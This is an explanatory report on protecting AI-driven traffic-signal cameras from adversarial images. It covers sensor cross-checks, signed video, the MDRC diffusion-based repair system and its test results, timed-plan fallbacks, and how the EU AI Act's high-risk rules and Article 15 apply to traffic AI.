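An altered image does not affect a wire loop, a radar or the phones in the cars. Comparing their data with the camera's is therefore promising even against an attacker who knows exactly how the comparison works, because fooling it requires access to another device. However, each device measures something different. A loop detects only vehicles above it, so a single loop at the stop line cannot distinguish a queue of five from a queue of twenty. Radar measures position and speed but may lose track of stopped vehicles.

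Phone location data can expose a long false queue but not a short one. If one vehicle in five contains a phone that reports its position, the chance that a real queue of 20 vehicles contains no such phone is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, so a 20-vehicle queue without one would be suspicious. For a queue of five, the chance is 33%, so the absence of such phones would be weak evidence that the queue is false.

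False buses should be easier to expose, since transport operators usually know where their buses are. A junction could grant priority only when the camera detects a bus and the operator's records also place one there. A car with a printed pattern on its bonnet would fail that check even if the object detector classified it as a bus.

Requiring two kinds of evidence could also reduce false alarms. Suppose the loop and the camera disagree by chance in 1% of checks. If these disagreements were unrelated to the input check's errors, the two would coincide 864 times a day, so there would be 864 false alarms instead of 86,400. The real number would probably be higher, because glare can spoil the camera's count and also trigger the input check. An alarm caused by glare could still be useful, since the count would be wrong even without an attack.

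*V2I Defense*, the project page for Shen and colleagues' method of checking vehicle messages against roadside sensors, describes another way to filter alarms. The software runs the signal controller's calculation with and without a suspicious vehicle and compares the delays. The same idea could work for cameras. If the loop and camera counts differ by two vehicles but lead to the same green times, staff don't need an alarm. A small but repeated shift in green time might still go unnoticed, so the software would also have to add up the differences over an hour or more.

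When a camera and a loop give different readings, comparing them does not show which one is wrong, and loops fail often enough that staff may blame the loop. A third source can settle the matter only if it is independent of the other two. Data from a camera, a loop and a radar may all pass through the same roadside cabinet, where one intruder could alter all three.

### Signed video

Digital signatures can reveal changes to the video stream without any analysis of what the picture shows. The camera can attach a signature to each frame, calculated from the frame's exact pixel values and a secret key. If an intruder changes a single value by even one brightness level, the signature no longer matches. If the signature also covers the time of capture, the check detects replayed footage too. Hasan and colleagues plan to study cryptographic protection of frames, among other defences.

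Tramèr's theorem does not prevent signature checking from working, because the software does not have to infer tampering from the image's content. The receiving software must verify the frame before anything resizes or compresses it again. A signature is also useless if the attacker controls the camera and its key, or has put a misleading pattern in the scene itself, which the camera would then record accurately and sign.

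### Visible patches on unwatched feeds

People can see a printed patch, but a city with 1,000 cameras cannot have somebody watching every feed. Suppose an operator cycles through 100 of them, looking at each for ten seconds in every 1,000 seconds. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour through a 60-metre view is visible for about 4.5 seconds, so the chance that the operator sees it at all is about 1.5%. A patched van parked in view would appear every 17 minutes, but only in a small picture among many. If the cameras send only vehicle counts to the traffic centre, nobody there sees the patch.

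Software could search for patches instead, but PatchCleanser, the best-known method with a guarantee, does not suit traffic images. It covers one part of an image at a time and checks whether the model's output changes. This works when covering part of an ordinary image doesn't change its label. Zimmer and colleagues point out that it fails on speed-limit signs, because covering a digit can make the limit ambiguous. Vehicle counting has the same problem, because covering part of a busy road hides real cars and changes the count even when there is no patch.

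## Keeping signals running on doubtful data: the MDRC system

When an input check raises an alarm, the signal controller has to choose the next phase within seconds. It can keep using the suspect readings, switch to a timed plan, or use an estimate of the real traffic. MDRC, a system that researchers in Finland, Macau and Australia presented in September 2026, supplies such an estimate. It sits between the sensors and the controller. Once a separate check has flagged the readings, a generative model calculates a plausible traffic state, such as the queue in each lane, and passes it to the controller. The controller stays the same, so a city could add MDRC to either a conventional system or a learned one.

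### How a diffusion model removes corruption

MDRC uses a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. To train it, the researchers take ordinary traffic states and add random noise in up to 100 steps. A neural network learns to predict that noise. For a single reading, the mixture at a given step is

noisy value = √a × true value + √(1 − a) × noise,

where a falls as the noise increases. With a prediction of the noise, the software can work backwards:

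estimate = (noisy value − √(1 − a) × predicted noise) / √a.

Suppose the software stores a queue of 20 vehicles as 2.0, a is 0.64 and the noise is −1. The noisy value is 0.8 × 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.0, which corresponds to 10 vehicles. If the network predicts noise of −0.8, the estimate is (1.0 + 0.48) / 0.8 = 1.85, or 18.5 vehicles. The software then mixes this estimate with a smaller amount of noise and repeats the calculation until no noise remains. MDRC uses a variant that skips many of the steps to save time.

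The software starts from a junction's suspect readings and treats the attacker's changes as noise. It also receives the four preceding traffic states and the last signal phase, which narrow down what the true readings could be. For example, a queue of 20 cars cannot disappear in a second while the light is red.

If a sensor has failed completely, its readings contain nothing to clean, so the software generates the missing values from scratch. At every step, it combines them with readings from the working sensors. The result should therefore fit those readings, but this requires identifying which sensors are working.

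Traffic differs between cities, so the team trained the model with Reptile, a method that starts from shared settings, trains briefly on each city's data and records how the settings change. It then adds a tenth of the average change to the shared settings. If training would raise a setting from 1.0 to 2.0 in one city and to 1.4 in another, the average change is 0.7 and the shared setting moves to 1.07. Over many rounds, the shared settings become a starting point from which the model can adapt to a new city with little data.

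### Earlier robust controllers

Transport researchers have long filled in missing sensor data, as *Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control* (2023) describes. The controller itself can also be prepared for failures. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019) trained a controller with dropout, which randomly blanks out values during training. With all sensors working, the average simulated trip took 202 seconds under learned control and 341 under fixed timings. In four failure scenarios, trips took 259 to 437 seconds without dropout and 222 to 286 with it. Trips under the controller trained with dropout were shorter than under fixed timings in all four scenarios, but without dropout they were longer in two.

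*DiffLight* (2024) applied a diffusion model to signal control with missing data. *RobustLight* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used one to repair both noisy and missing readings for an existing controller, and reported improvements of up to 50.43% over using the unrepaired readings. RobustLight is MDRC's predecessor and the main method the team compared it against. It needs a separate model for each city. In timing tests on two networks, RobustLight took 0.13 to 1.5 seconds per repair, while MDRC took 0.03 to 0.16 seconds.

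### Simulated attacks and sensor failures

The team tested MDRC on seven simulated traffic datasets from Jinan, Hangzhou and New York. Some attacks added random noise to the readings, while others used queries to the controller to find the changes, within a set limit, that would most alter its choice of phase or make it choose badly. To simulate sensor failure, the team removed all readings from one or two of the four directions.

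Under attack, average travel time was 6.77% lower with MDRC. The paper does not name the comparison method for this figure, but the largest reduction it gives, 26.18%, matches the difference from RobustLight. Under sensor failure, travel time was 12.75% lower than with RobustLight. The table gives some individual results in seconds. CoLight and MPLight are learned controllers, and max-pressure is the simple formula that compares upstream and downstream queues.

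| Network, controller and problem | Fixed-time control | No repair | RobustLight | MDRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1, CoLight, attack to make it choose badly | 428 | 521 | 388 | 286 |
| Hangzhou 1, CoLight, attack to change its choice | 496 | 755 | 323 | 352 |
| Hangzhou 1, MPLight, attack to change its choice | 496 | 314 | 318 | 331 |
| Hangzhou 1, MPLight, half the readings missing | 496 | 868 | 825 | 395 |
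| Jinan 2, max-pressure, half the readings missing | 369 | 1,210 | 756 | 912 |

In the third row, the attack did little harm and both repair methods made traffic slightly worse. In the last row, MDRC cut travel time by a quarter, but fixed-time control would have been more than twice as fast.

The 12.75% figure is the difference in total travel time across five Jinan and Hangzhou datasets and two controllers, so it does not cover New York. It combines tests at two levels of missing data, and MDRC's advantage over its predecessor, RobustLight, comes entirely from the more severe one. With half the readings missing, travel times were 19.6% shorter with MDRC than with RobustLight, but with a quarter missing they were 1.4% longer.

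A comparison with fixed-time control is more useful to a city, because any city can switch to a timed plan. Across the same five datasets and three controllers, MDRC beat fixed-time control in all 15 cases with a quarter of the readings missing, and in 9 of 15 with half missing. Without repair, the controllers beat fixed-time control in 10 cases with a quarter missing and in none with half missing.

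Moving the model to a new city worked less reliably. On one Jinan dataset with random noise, the average trip took 482 seconds without repair and 640 seconds with a model that had no local training. Adapting the model to 100 local samples reduced the average to 313 seconds. On a New York dataset with a quarter of the readings missing, MDRC without local training did worse than RobustLight. The researchers suggest that the controller there shares information between junctions, so a poor estimate at one could affect others.

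### Real roadside data and a nine-hour hardware run

The team also used an hour of morning-peak measurements from a real junction, with one reading per second from each of 12 channels, which correspond to different traffic movements. The researchers disabled half the channels and compared the reconstructed values with the hidden measurements. Reconstruction came closer to the real measurements than leaving the channels blank, and adapting the model to local data reduced the error further.

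A blank channel is a weak baseline, because traffic changes little from one second to the next and repeating the last good reading might also work well for a short time. In a long outage, the model would have to rely on its own earlier estimates, and errors could build up. The test used recorded data and did not control any signals, so it measured only how well MDRC recovered the readings.

In a separate test at a real junction, four roadside radars sent data through a small computer to a server, which recommended phases to a commercial signal controller. The system ran for 9.16 hours and produced a decision in all but 69 of its one-second cycles (99.79%). All of its recommendations were within the signal plan.

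The 99.79% shows that the equipment and data connection were dependable, but it does not measure the quality of the repairs. The researchers timed MDRC's calculations separately, at about 28 milliseconds, and added 10 milliseconds for the rest of the process. The 38-millisecond total fits easily within a one-second cycle. The run involved no cameras or simulated attack, and the team reports no change in drivers' delays.

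### Missed alarms and plausible mistakes

MDRC cannot detect an attack. In the main simulations, the researchers applied it to every altered reading, which assumes an alarm that never fails. They also tested it with half the readings missing and an alarm that identified only some of the missing channels.

| Missing channels identified | Jinan 1, average trip (seconds) | Hangzhou 1, average trip (seconds) |
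|---|---|---|
| None (no repair) | 704 | 667 |
| 60% | 485 | 585 |
| 80% | 386 | 536 |

The Hangzhou figures with repair are for a model adapted to local data. Even an imperfect alarm helped, but only the Jinan result with 80% of channels identified beat fixed-time control, under which the average trip in the main tests took 428 seconds in Jinan and 496 in Hangzhou. The alarm in this test never flagged a working channel. False alarms could be common in a real city, and each would lead the system to replace a correct reading with an estimate. The team did not measure how much harm this would do.

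All the simulated attacks changed the traffic numbers directly, so they may not resemble the errors that an altered image causes. Such an image might add ten vehicles to two lanes and leave every other reading correct. If the alarm identifies the camera, the software can discard that camera's readings and treat it as a failed sensor. This resembles the case with one direction missing, in which MDRC always did better than fixed-time control. If the alarm identifies only the junction, the software has to clean all the readings together, and a false queue of ordinary length might remain because it looks like normal traffic.

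An attacker could try to cause such a queue. The simulations did not test this, because their targeted attacks took the controller into account but not the repair step.

The researchers prove an upper limit on the recovery error, which depends on how well the network predicts noise, how many steps the software skips and how closely the starting data match the model's assumptions. This limit applies to the overall distribution of recovered states, so it does not guarantee that any particular state is correct. A program that ignored the sensors and picked random moments from past traffic would be useless for setting the lights, yet it would have no error by this measure because its states would be as common as real ones. If a football match has just ended near a flagged camera, the model might fill in the usual short queue while hundreds of cars are waiting.

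### Falling back to a timed plan

Under the model requirements in FHWA's *Arterial Management Program*, an adaptive system should stop adapting when a detector chosen by the operator fails. Without disrupting traffic, it should then either switch to a time-of-day plan, which needs no estimate of current traffic, or let each junction run independently.

How switching to a time-of-day plan affects delay depends on how busy the roads are. *Applicability of Adaptive Traffic Control Systems in Nevada's Urban Areas* compares an optimised time-of-day plan with SCATS, a widely used adaptive system, in a simulation of Boulder Highway. In one set of runs, most northbound detectors had failed. When traffic was at or below its evening-peak level, the plan caused 1% to 9% less delay than SCATS. It caused 30% more delay when traffic was 20% above that level, and 22% more when traffic was 50% above it.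 Switching to the plan on a quiet evening would therefore not increase delay, but switching during an exceptional rush could increase it substantially.

The simulation kept a minimum number of detectors working, and the failures had little effect on either system. It is therefore better evidence of how much performance a city loses by using a timed plan than of how well SCATS works with bad data. An old or badly tuned plan would also perform worse than this optimised one.

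Fixed-time control looks better relative to learned control as more sensors fail. Al Rafi and colleagues disabled detectors at random on ten simulated networks and tested a learned controller with and without a simpler reconstruction method than MDRC's. The table shows the number of networks on which the learned controller produced shorter trips than fixed-time control.

| Chance that each lane's detector fails | Readings left as they were | Readings reconstructed |
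|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 20% | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 50% | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 70% | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Reconstruction did not increase the number of networks on which the learned controller won, and it reduced that number when half the detectors had failed. The two highest failure rates were outside the range used in training, which may explain part of the poor performance. Together with the MDRC results, this suggests that a city should consider reconstruction when it loses a camera or two, and a timed plan when it loses half its sensors.

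### Capping the influence of one sensor

A city can also limit how much any one sensor can change the signal timing, whether or not an alarm has gone off. In the earlier example of a 100-second cycle, a camera that missed 15 of 20 waiting vehicles cut the north–south green from 50 seconds to 20. If the controller could change each green by at most 10 seconds from an even split, that road would still get 40 seconds. By the rule of thumb, this would clear 18 of the 20 vehicles instead of 8.

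The cap wastes time when traffic really is uneven. With 32 vehicles waiting in one direction and 8 in the other, an uncapped split of 80 and 20 seconds would clear both queues. The capped split of 60 and 40 would clear only 28 of the 32 and give the other direction 21 seconds more than it needed. Engineers would have to set the cap according to each junction's normal range of traffic, and loosen it where demand varies widely.

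Using the median of several readings also limits a sensor's influence. If a loop, a radar and a camera under attack report 5, 6 and 26 vehicles, the average is 12.3 but the median is 6. The median stays between the other two readings however large the false count is. This method requires three sensors that measure the same thing, which many junctions lack.

No published experiment appears to have tested either limit against altered camera images. The closest evidence comes from *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control*, which compares a controller that uses only detector queues with one that also uses data from connected vehicles. In the simulation, detectors in 30% of lanes missed some vehicles. When the share of missed vehicles rose from 10% to 50%, average delay rose by 27 seconds with the detector-only controller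 and by 3.5 seconds with the other. The connected-vehicle data greatly reduced the effect of missed vehicles, but the errors were random rather than chosen by an attacker.

### Calling an operator

An operator can look at the live video, compare it with other cameras and send somebody to the junction. The main drawback is the staff time this takes. *MalLight* (2024), a study of signal faults, describes remote monitoring as seldom effective because it needs so many people.

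Whether this is practical depends on the number of alarms. In the earlier example of a city with 1,000 cameras, 17 false alarms a day remained after a minute's wait. At five minutes each, they would take one person about an hour and a half. The 7,000 a day that remained after a wait of only three alarms would take 73 people working eight-hour shifts.

Traffic keeps arriving while the operator investigates, so the junction needs an automatic response. Flashing lights are a poor choice when only the vehicle count is in doubt. MalLight cites research on driver behaviour which found that flashing does not remove the safety risk of a faulty signal, and it can add to congestion. A timed plan or a reconstructed traffic state would keep the normal sequence of green lights running until the operator has checked the camera.

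## What the EU AI Act asks of AI used in road traffic

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will require suppliers of some traffic systems to guard against adversarial examples, which it explicitly mentions. The requirement applies only to "high-risk" systems, and it is not obvious which traffic cameras belong in that category.

### When traffic AI counts as high-risk

Point 2 of Annex III of the Act, reproduced on the legal site Springlex, lists as high-risk those AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, among other infrastructure. Software that helps to manage traffic is therefore high-risk only if it is a safety component.

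The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of "safety component" in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The supplier defines the intended purpose, but the consequences of a failure do not depend on how the supplier describes the product.

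The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) add the further condition that the operator must be a road authority or transport-systems operator that its national government has identified as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same camera could therefore be high-risk in a capital city but not in a small town. The law firm McCann FitzGerald calls the combined conditions a "narrow gateway" in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

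That condition is open to dispute. Annex III puts "critical" before "digital infrastructure" but not before "road traffic", although the point's heading is "Critical infrastructure". The Commission acknowledges in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act. The Commission also published the draft in May, before the new definition took effect on 27 July.

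### A camera that adjusts green times for flow

If software uses a camera's vehicle counts to set green times only to shorten waits, the supplier could argue that this is performance optimisation. The draft guidelines exclude systems that only improve efficiency, and under them assessors should consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. A junction has such backups, since the conflict monitor stops crossing directions from getting green together and the minimum green times stay the same however wrong the count is.

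The Commission's examples contradict the supplier. The draft's high-risk examples include AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly, and a control system that can give some road users priority. The Commission says a malfunction in the latter could cause gridlock, block ambulances and lead to more accidents. The only flow-optimisation system that the draft excludes from the high-risk category is an analytics platform that does not trigger changes to the traffic management itself. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the same examples.

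The draft does not explain well why adjusting green times is a safety function. It says that the system protects the "physical integrity" of traffic management, but not how. It is also inconsistent about whether a system can be a safety component if traffic or infrastructure can operate without it. The draft counts the fact that traffic can flow without the analytics platform against calling the platform a safety component. But bridges can also operate without AI that recognises heavy vehicles, and the draft treats this as helping to make the AI an additional safety component.

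Under the July definition, the classification depends mainly on whether a wrong green time would endanger anyone. The simulations of false queues measured delay, not injuries, so they don't show whether it would. A supplier could reasonably claim that a system that only optimises flow within fixed safety limits falls outside the amended text, but this would contradict the Commission's published example. The claim would be weaker if the software also gave priority to ambulances.

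A supplier might instead sell the vehicle counter as an analytics product and let the city connect it to the lights. If that connection made the counter a high-risk system, the city could become the "provider", the party with most of the legal duties. Under the amended Act, the original supplier must then share technical documentation and known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody may turn the product into a high-risk system. A city should check for such a clause before it buys.

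### A camera that extends green for a pedestrian

Suppose the camera detects a person who is still crossing, and the software extends the pedestrian's green. The purpose is to prevent an injury, which closely fits the new definition. None of the Commission's road-traffic examples covers this case.

The supplier could reply that a pedestrian the camera misses still gets the ordinary crossing time, which is true as long as the city hasn't shortened it. If the city shortens that time because it trusts the camera, a missed pedestrian faces a danger that did not exist before. A person walking at 0.8 metres per second needs 15 seconds to cross a 12-metre road. If the city cuts the crossing time from 15 seconds to 10 and the camera misses that person, they will still have 4 metres to go when the time runs out.

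The draft's wording is also hard to apply to the pedestrian camera, because five of the six safety functions it lists refer to the physical integrity of infrastructure, not people. However, Recital 55 of the Act includes systems that directly protect people's health and safety. Together with the new definition, this makes the pedestrian camera a much clearer safety component than the flow camera. The pedestrian camera would still have to meet the critical-entity condition if the Commission's interpretation is right.

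An attack on such a camera could be more serious than a badly timed green light. Hasan and colleagues have removed pedestrians from recorded junction video, although they did not connect the altered video to a traffic signal.

It is also unclear how to classify an AI input check that protects the pedestrian camera. The draft excludes AI used solely for cybersecurity but includes AI that supervises another system's safety function, and an input check arguably serves both purposes.

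### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The supplier's instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through a backup or fail-safe plan.

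The system must also withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change its outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The supplier must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack. One kind is "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", also called "adversarial examples" in the law.

A printed pattern on a car bonnet and a faint change to the video both fit the Act's description of adversarial examples. Replayed footage fits less well because its images are ordinary, but the general duty to withstand attacks by outsiders should cover someone who exploits an unprotected video connection to replay it.

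In the United States, FHWA's model requirements for adaptive systems are more specific about backups, but the fallback they describe depends on a detector failing, and a misled camera has not failed in the ordinary sense. In China, the Beijing News called for a fallback, but this was a newspaper's advice, not an official rule. A Chinese supplier would have to comply with the AI Act if it sold a high-risk system in the EU, but the Act does not cover Beijing's own signals.

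The 2026 amendments also let some suppliers meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. According to the European Parliament and Council, this applies only to the extent that the supplier's declaration under that law covers those requirements. A city should therefore check that the declaration covers adversarial examples, not only matters such as passwords and software updates.

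### Later deadlines and older systems

The duties for high-risk AI systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including road traffic |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI covered by EU product-safety laws |
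| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A supplier that has sold at least one unit of a system before December 2027 may keep selling the same system without meeting the new duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. A city could buy a camera system that does not yet comply in 2029, a year before the 2030 deadline. Suppliers and regulators may disagree about whether retraining the vision model is a significant change. If it counts as one, a supplier would have a reason to postpone retraining, even when retraining would make the model harder to fool.

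### Standards for accuracy and attack testing

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but sets no figure that an engineer can test against. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2025 legal and technical analysis of the article, discusses how hard it is to put into practice. The EU intends harmonised standards to supply the detail. A supplier who follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal has a "presumption of conformity", which means that the authorities have to prove any breach. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas for which it has requested standards, including separate entries for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

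The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026, according to *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) by CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's standards organisations. It took effect under the Act on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. It covers a supplier's quality management, such as its procedures and responsibilities, so it does not limit how many vehicles a camera may miss.

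A draft cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is more relevant to altered images. Its clauses cover choosing which attacks to test, how much the attacker knows and acceptance criteria. The draft covers all kinds of high-risk AI, so it is unlikely to specify an acceptable queue error for a junction. Its definition of an adversarial example requires a "small perturbation", which seems to exclude bold printed patterns, but its broader term "model evasion" should include them.

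According to the draft, no measure can eliminate every risk. If a supplier cannot reasonably implement a technique, it may use another and justify the choice in the documentation. This flexibility is sensible given how many input checks have failed against informed attackers, but it leaves much to the supplier's judgement.

The public enquiry on the draft cybersecurity standard ran until 14 July (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 18282*, 2026). Under an exceptional measure, an AI standard can skip the final vote after a positive enquiry (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If CEN and CENELEC do this with the cybersecurity draft, cities will have to wait for the next version to comment. In November, the EU's Ombudswoman asked for more openness about how such standards are written (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency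 around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### What a city could ask a supplier to show

Suppliers of traffic AI will mostly assess their own systems, because among the uses listed in Annex III, the Act currently provides for outside assessors only for biometric systems. Much will therefore depend on what cities write into their contracts. A city can demand compliance before the legal classification is clear. The European Commission says that buyers may require it in a contract whether or not they are critical entities, and need not reveal their status.

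Under the Act, a supplier that claims a use listed in Annex III poses no significant risk must document that assessment before selling the system. The city could ask for a copy.

The contract could name the attacks to test, since the law does not. For a roadside camera, these might include printed patterns seen from the camera's real height and distance, faint changes to the video, and replayed footage. The city should also require the tests to assume that the attacker knows about any input check.

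Average accuracy can be high despite a serious error. Suppose a system monitors 20 approaches with 20 vehicles on each, and an attack hides every vehicle on one approach. The system still counts 380 of the 400 vehicles, or 95%, but drivers on that approach may get only the minimum green, or no green if the approach is not on recall. The city should therefore ask how large the error can get on any single approach and how long an attack can sustain it.

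It would be even more useful to define the limit by how the lights behave. A contract might require that no listed attack changes a green by more than 10 seconds or makes a waiting driver miss more than one cycle. The supplier could check this in a workshop by feeding altered recordings through the vision model into a signal controller, which would test the camera, the controller and the green-time limits together.

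The city would need a stricter limit and many more tests for the pedestrian camera. If the camera detected the pedestrian in all 300 staged crossings, its true miss rate could still be about 1% (at 95% confidence). Where 50 people a day need extra time, that rate would mean one missed pedestrian every two days. The 1% figure also applies only to conditions like those in the test, and an attacker would look for conditions in which the camera does worse.

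The supplier should repeat the tests whenever it retrains the model or replaces the camera. It should also demonstrate the fallback by flagging a camera as unreliable during heavy traffic and showing which plan the junction switches to, how quickly it switches and how much delay results. The Act does not set an acceptable delay, so the city would have to choose one.
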